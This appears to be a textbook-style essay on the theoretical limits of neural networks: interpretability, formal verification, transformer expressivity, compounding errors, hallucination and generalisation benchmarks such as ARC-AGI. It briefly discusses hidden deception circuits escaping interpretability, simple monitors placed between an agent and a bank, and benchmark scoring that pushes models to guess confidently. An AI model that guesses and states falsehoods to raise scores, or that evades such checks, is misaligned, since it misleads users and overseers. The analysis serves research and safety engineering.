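*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a test of whether an explanation of a network's behaviour is complete. The researcher keeps the internal variables included in the explanation and replaces all the others with baseline values, such as the network's activity on unrelated inputs. If the behaviour persists, the explanation includes enough variables. The whole network passes this test trivially because nothing is left to replace, so a useful explanation must also be small. The smallest faithful explanation may still be too large for a person to understand, in which case the behaviour could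 fairly be called emergent.

Many explanations of a network rely on a second, more readable network, but two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. Finding no circuit for deception in the readable copy therefore does not show that the original lacks one. Tools based on such findings can also fail without warning, as when engineers steer a model by adding a pattern to its activity and the pattern stops working on some new kind of input.

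Barez and colleagues suggest that some of this may be unavoidable, because any translation of a network into human concepts loses information. This is the closest thing here to a reason why networks must by nature lack usable parts, but it isn't a very strong one. The specification of a currency converter also leaves out almost everything about how the code works, which engineers find useful. The loss matters only if what the description leaves out can make the system fail. Nobody can currently tell when this is true of a large model, but there is no proof, like the one about the perceptron, that telling will remain impossible.

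### Proofs about networks

Formal verification avoids the need to understand a network. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network has some property for every input in a given range.

The two-node network that solved the perceptron's problem is small enough to verify by hand. If its inputs add up to s, the first node gives s and the second gives s − 1, or zero if s − 1 is negative. The output is the first node's value minus twice the second's. Suppose a designer needs the output to stay below 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.9 and 1. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing cannot cover them all. But s must be between 1.8 and 2, so the first node gives at most 2 and the second at least 0.8. The output therefore cannot exceed 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is below the 0.5 limit.

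This bound is loose because it pairs the first node's highest value with the second node's lowest, and the two never occur together. The true maximum is 0.2. If the inputs range from 0.85 to 1, the same reasoning gives a bound of 0.6, which is too high for the proof, although the true maximum is 0.3. The verifier can then halve the range of each input and treat the four combinations separately. The bounds become 0.45, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.3, which are all low enough for the proof. But halving the ranges of n inputs produces 2ⁿ cases, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and split more cleverly, but some problems can still be too hard for them.

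*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows how much the best verification tools have improved. One set of problems uses 45 networks, each with 300 nodes, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the proofs originally took days, and the tools are now allowed about two minutes for each. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of the properties to be proved involve changing only one pixel. The transformers have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten classes. The K2 Team's largest model has 61 layers and about 2,700 times as many weights as the image classifier.

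Accuracy and provability also do not always go together. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. The property to be verified is that the network still labels a photograph correctly after any shift in its colour values of up to 2 steps out of 255.

| Network | Correct on the original photographs | Proved correct for every such shift | Verifier ran out of time |
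|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier proved less about it, at least partly because verification timed out more often.

Verifiers are programs too, and they sometimes give wrong answers. The winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, and its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI write much of it. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

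For language models, defining what to verify may be a bigger obstacle than size. A verifier needs a property that somebody can write down exactly. "The label does not change" is exact but modest, since a network that called every photograph a cat would satisfy it for any photograph of a cat. Nobody has an exact definition of a helpful answer or a fair refund. In one set of language problems in the competition, a language model turns a user's question into a list of numbers, and a small network decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every list of numbers within a certain region around the question and its rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

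### Networks built from modules

If large networks are hard to check after training, developers could build them differently from the start. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft computers is practical only if the designers build a system that suits it.

Many current models look modular, but training rather than a specification determines what each part does. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains from eight to several hundred small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A change in one layer can also alter which experts the router picks in later layers. Barez and colleagues therefore count this design as an extra difficulty in tracing circuits. The K2 Team's five specialists are closer to what Boiten wants because different groups could work on them in parallel, although a specialist's test results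 may not hold for the merged model.

Researchers have also built transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each node connects to only a few others, so its role is easier to follow. Barez and colleagues list these transformers among several designs meant to be interpretable from the start, but deployed systems still use conventional designs.

A neural network can be verified in parts. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Duong and colleagues that uses assume-guarantee reasoning. Roughly, one proof shows that the first part of a network always outputs values within a certain range, and another shows that the second part behaves properly whenever it receives values in that range. Together the proofs cover the whole network, so nobody has to analyse it all at once. This is compositional reasoning in Boiten's sense, applied to a trained network. It counts against the premise No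 addition, that nobody could ever supply the missing property, but it has not yet produced a dependable language model.

### A check around the network

The more practical approach is to leave the network as it is and limit the damage it can do. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this for ordinary software in 1993, advising designers to put safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems and to keep safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. An AI agent's harness is ordinary software, so such a monitor can run there. In the airline's case, a short program between the agent and the bank could confirm that the booking exists, that nobody has refunded it before, and that the refund does not exceed the fare.

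The gain can be large. Littlewood and John Rushby studied pairs of systems in which one is complex and the other is so simple that it may be "possibly perfect". Applied to a network and a check, their reasoning gives

chance of a harmful error ≤ (network's error rate) × (probability that the check has any fault)

If the agent proposes a wrong payment once in 1,000 requests, and there is a 1% chance that the check contains a fault that could let one through, the probability that a given request leads to a wrong payment is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because whether the check contains a fault does not depend on how hard the request is. It was not valid for the three voting programs, which tended to fail on the same hard inputs.

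The 1% figure needs a justification, such as a proof or a very simple design. A second language model would therefore be a poor choice for this check. It might catch many errors, but nobody could argue that it is probably perfect, so we would have to measure how often both models fail together to know how much it helps. A proof checker is a much better candidate, because it is a comparatively small program that accepts only what follows by rule.

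With such a check in place, a dependable system can contain a network that is neither compositional nor especially reliable. The claim that no addition can make such a system reliable is therefore false for tasks of this kind, as Boiten's own exceptions imply. How widely this applies depends on how many tasks have a suitable check. The airline's program can block an excessive refund, but it cannot tell whether a passenger's account of a missed connection justifies a refund. It doesn't catch the network's errors on that question, and only testing can show how often they occur.

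Someone or something else also has to handle each rejected request. The airline can pass it to a clerk. An aircraft on final approach cannot wait for a person, so it would need a simpler controller ready to take over, and engineers would have to make that controller dependable without relying on the network.

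## Mathematical arguments that limits or errors are built in

The four conditions on the perceptron's weights applied to every single-layer perceptron, including ones nobody had built yet. Testing could not have shown this. Researchers have since looked for similar proofs about today's systems. Their arguments concern what a transformer can compute, what any system can learn from data, how errors add up over a long task, and why language models state falsehoods. Most of the mathematics is sound, so the main question is whether real systems meet its assumptions.

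### What a single pass can compute

Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups, then swaps two cups at a time. Anyone with a list of 1,000 swaps can find the ball by tracking its position one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately processes all 1,000 swaps together, using the same number of layers however long the list is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that every number inside it has at most c·log₂ n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. TC⁰ consists of the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. The number of gates may grow no faster than some power of n, and the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates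 from input to output, must stay constant as n grows.

The proof turns the transformer into a circuit, layer by layer. A number with c·log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a lookup table can replace any calculation on it, and a table of that size needs three levels of gates. Attention also adds up n numbers, which threshold gates can do at constant depth. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels of gates, whatever the length of the input.

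The assumption about bits is generous, since real models use 16 or fewer for most calculations. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses. The limit is tighter if the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), such a transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which provably excludes telling whether most of a long string's symbols are 1s.

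The cup problem is as hard as simulating any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Most experts believe that TC⁰ does not contain this problem, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might contain everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length. Experiments by Li and colleagues (2024) in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* are consistent with the common belief. Transformers trained to combine rearrangements of five items and answer immediately were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing.

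In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove one limit without relying on any unproved assumption. The task is a chain of L lookups in which each result determines the next. A transformer with L layers cannot complete the chain if its width (attention heads × vector length × bits per number) is at most n^(1/2⁴ᴸ), where n is the number of input tokens. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the theorem covers only widths up to 1.06, which is narrower than any real model.

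All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. On inputs of ordinary length, a fixed network can do more than the cup example suggests. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine all the swaps in pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method for any finite-state machine. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000. Those figures imply about four more layers for each doubling of the input, so the 61 layers of the K2 Team's largest model would be enough for about 16,000 symbols, if training found the right weights.

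### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that the TC⁰ limit does not apply to a model that reads its own output. With a chain of thought, a model can write down where the ball is after each swap, which makes every step easy.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate tokens it generates before answering. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate every finite-state machine. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

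To prove this, they had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network has nowhere to store the tape, but it can reconstruct whatever it needs:

1. It adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape.
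2. It searches for the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
3. It reads from that token the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The construction used an idealised form of attention, in which only the best-matching positions count. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit. It also showed that, under an idealised training procedure that favours simple networks, a model trained on long enough examples would handle longer ones correctly.

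*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) addresses rounding. In its construction, a common 16-bit number format is accurate enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, provided the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. The paper also studies models that periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary alone, much as some harnesses make them do. Such a model needs only enough context to hold the memory a calculation uses, however long the calculation runs. In the experiments, small models that wrote summaries solved very hard Sudokus reliably, while equally small models that wrote one long chain of thought failed beyond a certain length.

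The extra tokens help because each depends on the ones before it. With meaningless filler tokens, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, therefore argue that a field built on parallel computation faces a basic limit on problems that must be solved one step at a time. This is a good argument for giving models more sequential computation. A chain of thought already does this, but a calculation with a billion steps would take about a billion passes through the network. In practice, a model can write a short program for the calculation and have the harness run it.

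This case resembles the perceptron's. "Lack" is probably true of a transformer that answers in one pass, but "No addition" is false because developers supplied the missing ability while keeping the network. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

### Whether human-like behaviour can be learned

Finding the right weights for a neural network can be extremely hard in theory. In 1992, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden nodes and one output node, each either on or off. They proved that deciding whether any weights make it classify a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this result concerns the worst case. Developers do not need a perfect fit, and they routinely train networks with billions of weights,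 so the examples they meet in practice are evidently not the worst ones.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much larger claim. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do in various situations. Her data are free of errors, she can collect as many examples as she has time for, and she may use any learning method, present or future. She needs an algorithm A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

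Pr[A(s) is a human-like response to s] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, |B| is the number of possible responses, and |Bₛ| is the number that a person might give. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some power of n. If 4 of 1,000 responses are human-like, guessing produces one 0.4% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the algorithm has to produce one only 0.41% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts. Even so, according to the theorem, no method can produce such an algorithm in a feasible amount of time.

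The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of data pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara had already proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the pairs and test the resulting algorithm on new ones. Her algorithm would beat chance if a perfect program existed, and otherwise it could not. A few repetitions would make the result reliable and give her a fast solution to an intractable problem, so her method cannot exist.

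Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They also conclude that anyone who finds it human-like has not tested it hard enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The theorem is meant to be about data on human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source. It shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate, which computer scientists have known for decades. Cryptographers, for instance, design functions whose outputs look random. Human behaviour is far more orderly. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

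To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the task of labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label them is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than medium grey.

One might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones nobody could learn from their results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down, and leaving it out makes the problem artificial. A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning methods, such as those that make some network designs particularly good with photographs. Guerzhoy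 argues only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and does not claim that it is learnable.

I think his objection is decisive against the theorem as a statement about AI.

 

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be a poor reason to start again with something else. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so the theorem would apply equally to every replacement that had to learn human-like behaviour from examples. It also concerns human-like behaviour, which many uses do not require. An airline's refund agent, for example, has to get refunds right but need not respond as a person would.

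### How errors compound

Yann LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is much simpler. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer has n tokens, then

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 0.004% of the time. The same formula applies to an agent that takes n steps.

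The formula assumes that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that one error makes the final result wrong. The last assumption is the weakest, because a system can often detect and correct a mistake. Suppose a checker examines each step, catches 99% of the errors and has the model try again. Out of 10,000 attempts, 9,900 are right and the checker catches 99 of the 100 errors. The system keeps the other 9,901 results, of which one is wrong, so the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

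| Steps | Success without a checker | Success with the checker and retries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 36% |

The retries add only about 1% to the work. But the model must have a fair chance of getting the step right on a retry, and the checker must not miss the same errors the model does.

LeCun's formula describes agents fairly well when nothing catches their errors. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks of increasing length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of LeCun's type fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly, which the formula does not predict.

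### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) tested how far error correction can go, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Apple's puzzle experiments had shown that language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

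The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. Each call to a language model dealt with one move, and several calls voted on it until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the chance that the vote goes wrong is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If p = 99% and the winning move needs a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle correctly is about 34%. A lead of four votes raises that to 99%. The actual system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

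Splitting up the task also helps because an early mistake in one long transcript stays in the model's context and can mislead it later. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same puzzle and one other, notes that giving the model only the current state removes this source of accumulating error.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. More votes would not fix a move that the model usually gets wrong, just as hard inputs made Knight and Leveson's programs fail together. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually well suited to voting, because every move is simple and people know how to divide the puzzle. A short program could solve it without any language model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. In most long jobs, working out the steps is part of the difficulty. The experiment disproves the claim that a language model's errors must compound, but does not show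 that agents avoid the problem in ordinary work.

### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looked for compounding in real results. METR had measured how agents' success depends on the time a person would need for a task, in a study by Kwa and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time explained the data well:

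chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One explanation is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

A constant risk implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. Kwa and colleagues measured a larger gap, of four to six times. Later researchers therefore fitted a more flexible curve,

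chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is lower, the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Those values imply a gap of about 3.5 to 6.6 times, which agrees with the measurements. Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task.

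The same paper explains why this conclusion may be premature. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour. After ten hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and only about 7% of them fail each hour. The risk appears to fall, although it is constant for each task. Running the same tasks many times and recording when each run fails would provide better evidence than one curve for all tasks.

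Either way, e is not a fixed property of language models. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length for 50% success doubled about every 207 days, which in Ord's original model means the risk per minute halved each time. They also compared failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. LeCun's formula shows how low the error rate must be for a task of a given length, but it does not show that the rate cannot fall that far.

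### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes make false statements with confidence, which people call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for certain models this is unavoidable. A model is calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match how often things occur in the kind of text it learned from. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts, the theorem says

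hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − a small correction

The proof uses a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text occur only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be absent from the training text. To be calibrated, the model must also produce about 20% of its birthday statements from outside the training text. But the training text doesn't indicate which day is right in these cases, and 364 of 365 days are wrong for any person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

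*Innovation* (2026) explains that the theorem's setting differs from ordinary use. The model produces statements without being asked a question, and a "fact" is any statement that can occur in the source of its training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia does not contain. The theorem also allows for uncalibrated models that never hallucinate, such as a program that only repeats its training facts.

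Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to models that answer questions. They showed that training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. Generating a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. As an example, they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got it right.

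Kalai and colleagues blame much of the persistence of hallucinations on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

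A model can, in principle, avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. It would also be of little use, so the practical question is how much a model can answer while keeping its errors rare.

OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper in 2025, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. The questions were chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use.

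| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, but it would have scored lower on a benchmark that counted only right answers. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was far from reliable at declining questions it would get wrong.

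The analysis by Kalai and colleagues does not depend on transformers or on predicting the next word. If asked for a birthday it had never come across, any replacement for LLMs would also have to look it up, guess or decline to answer.

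## Whether trained networks can handle new kinds of problems

Some critics believe that neural networks fail whenever a problem differs enough from their training data. The property P in their argument is the ability to generalise to new kinds of problems, and they are mostly concerned with capability. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but people can easily fill many other gaps in what they have learned. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even on hearing it for the first time. The critics believe that neural networks cannot fill gaps like this.

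### Systematic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the argument its classic form in 1988. They used the word "systematicity" for the ability of anyone who can think one thought to think the others that rearrange its parts. They explained this ability by arguing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind handles them with rules that apply to any suitable part. A rule for "X loves Y" works whoever X and Y are. A network of weighted nodes doesn't need such rules. It can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but someone could just as easily wire it to represent only one.

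The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later showed that rule-based systems have the same problem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a program that assembles sentences from words such as "John", "Mary" and "loves", but whose instructions permit "John loves Mary" and forbid "Mary loves John". Eponon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the problem with current AI is its architecture. They compare chain of thought and training on human feedback to a patch in Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. To explain why Venus never appears far from the Sun, Ptolemy had to assume that their motions were linked. The assumption gave the right answer, but nothing else in his theory required it.

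This is a fair complaint about a theory of the human mind, which should explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. An engineer only needs some kind of training that regularly produces networks that understand both sentences, even if other training would not. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks need not be systematic, which is a weaker claim than the premise Lack, that they cannot be.

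### Copying a number

Gary Marcus makes a more testable claim. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he says he has argued since 1998 that networks generalise within their training distribution, roughly the range of cases their data cover, but tend to break down outside it.

One of his examples was a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Suppose the numbers have four digits, with one input node and one output node for each. All the training examples are even, so they end in 0: the network learns to turn 0110 into 0110 and 1010 into 1010. When it then gets 0111, a person would expect 0111, but the network answers 0110. The reason lies in how gradient descent adjusts a weight w on an input x:

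change in w = −η × (error signal at the node) × x

For the last digit, x is 0 in every example, so the weights on that input never move from their random starting values. The last output node has learned to stay off because that was the correct output in every example, and training on a million more even numbers would not change this or the weights.

Infants do better on a comparable task. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants later noticed when entirely new syllables broke the pattern. The standard networks of the time could not extend a pattern to new syllables.

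Strictly speaking, the copying network makes no mistake, because "copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" fit the examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they treat all the digits alike, and designers can build in that preference by using the same weights for every position. What the network learns about copying a 1 in first place can then also apply in last place. Transformers share weights across positions in this way. Marcus had found a real defect in one kind of architecture, and larger networks of that kind would have had it too, but gradient-trained networks in general do not.

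### Practice at combining words

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could recombine words, an ability called compositional generalisation. The networks learned commands such as "walk twice" and "look and walk", but learned "jump" only by itself. They then failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice". Eponon and colleagues still cite this test, SCAN, as evidence that networks only memorise.

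By 2023, Lake and Baroni had largely solved it by training a small, standard transformer in a different way. Each exercise used its own invented language. The network might get three examples, in which "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and then have to say what "wif fep" meant. Because the words changed meaning in the next exercise, the network couldn't improve by memorising them, only by getting better at working out what words mean and combining them. It then handled new languages about as well as people did on the same test, and got over 99% of commands like "jump twice" right.

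This success was narrow, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network on exactly the skill the test required, and it still failed when an answer had to be longer than any in its training. But the result refuted the general claim that networks cannot learn to recombine familiar parts, and they achieved it without adding explicit rules to the network.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made Marcus's argument again, this time about reasoning models, in a paper called "The Illusion of Thinking". They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying a group across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that answered directly. The direct versions did as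 well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, all the models failed. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones.

Marcus notes that Claude solved fewer than 80% of seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none with eight disks. Its success rate fell more steeply than LeCun's formula for compounding errors predicts. Seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 255, so if the risk of error per move were constant, an 80% success rate at seven disks would imply a rate of 0.8^(255/127), or about 64%, at eight.

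Critics soon found faults in the tests. The models had to list every move. Solving the puzzle with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, but the models could write only about 64,000. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply, pointed out that models did well when asked for a program that would print the moves. He also showed that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution, because the boat held only three, so the models scored zero on them whatever they answered. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, though he thinks a machine with gigabytes of memory should do better.

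These replies do not explain the failure at eight disks, since 255 moves fit easily within the limit. They also do not explain why, as Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus, the models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to follow it. In mid-2025, then, reasoning models working alone could not dependably carry out a long procedure. But this is weak evidence about whether they can handle new kinds of problems, because the Tower of Hanoi is very old and solutions to it are all over the web. The later run of more than a million correct moves showed that the weakness with long procedures was not permanent, although researchers had to divide up the work for the models.

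### Chollet's definition and his first two tests

Testing the critics' claim properly requires problems that are not in any training data. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives his measure of intelligence as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence. A program that has practised on millions of hands may beat them both, but its skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data.

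Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be that every area enclosed by a green line turns yellow. The tasks rely only on basic notions such as objects and symmetry. Each has its own rule, and the official scoring uses hidden tasks. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in a task, and people take about 300 seconds.

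For years, the results fitted Marcus's view. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score in that year's contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, partly through test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights to the examples in each task before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase". Models that answer without a chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report. The critics therefore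 seem to have been right that a pretrained model lacks the ability to handle new kinds of problems when it answers immediately. But developers supplied much of that ability through further training and more computation per answer, without replacing the neural network.

AI systems took a little longer to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives a winning score of 24% for the 2025 contest, at a cost of $0.20 per task. The winners, from NVIDIA, used test-time training and artificially generated puzzles with a model of only four billion weights. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%.

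### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has to work out how each game behaves by trying things, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The scoring follows Chollet's definition. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, then

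level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can reason for any length of time between them. The developers tried each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can.

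At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, but it did not finish every level. OpenAI notes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that in at least one game, no leading model got past the first level under the official test conditions. Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as a human.

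In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a provider adapter, which is software that uses features of the model maker's own service. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also observed that Astra described each game in logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

### Why the harness mattered so much

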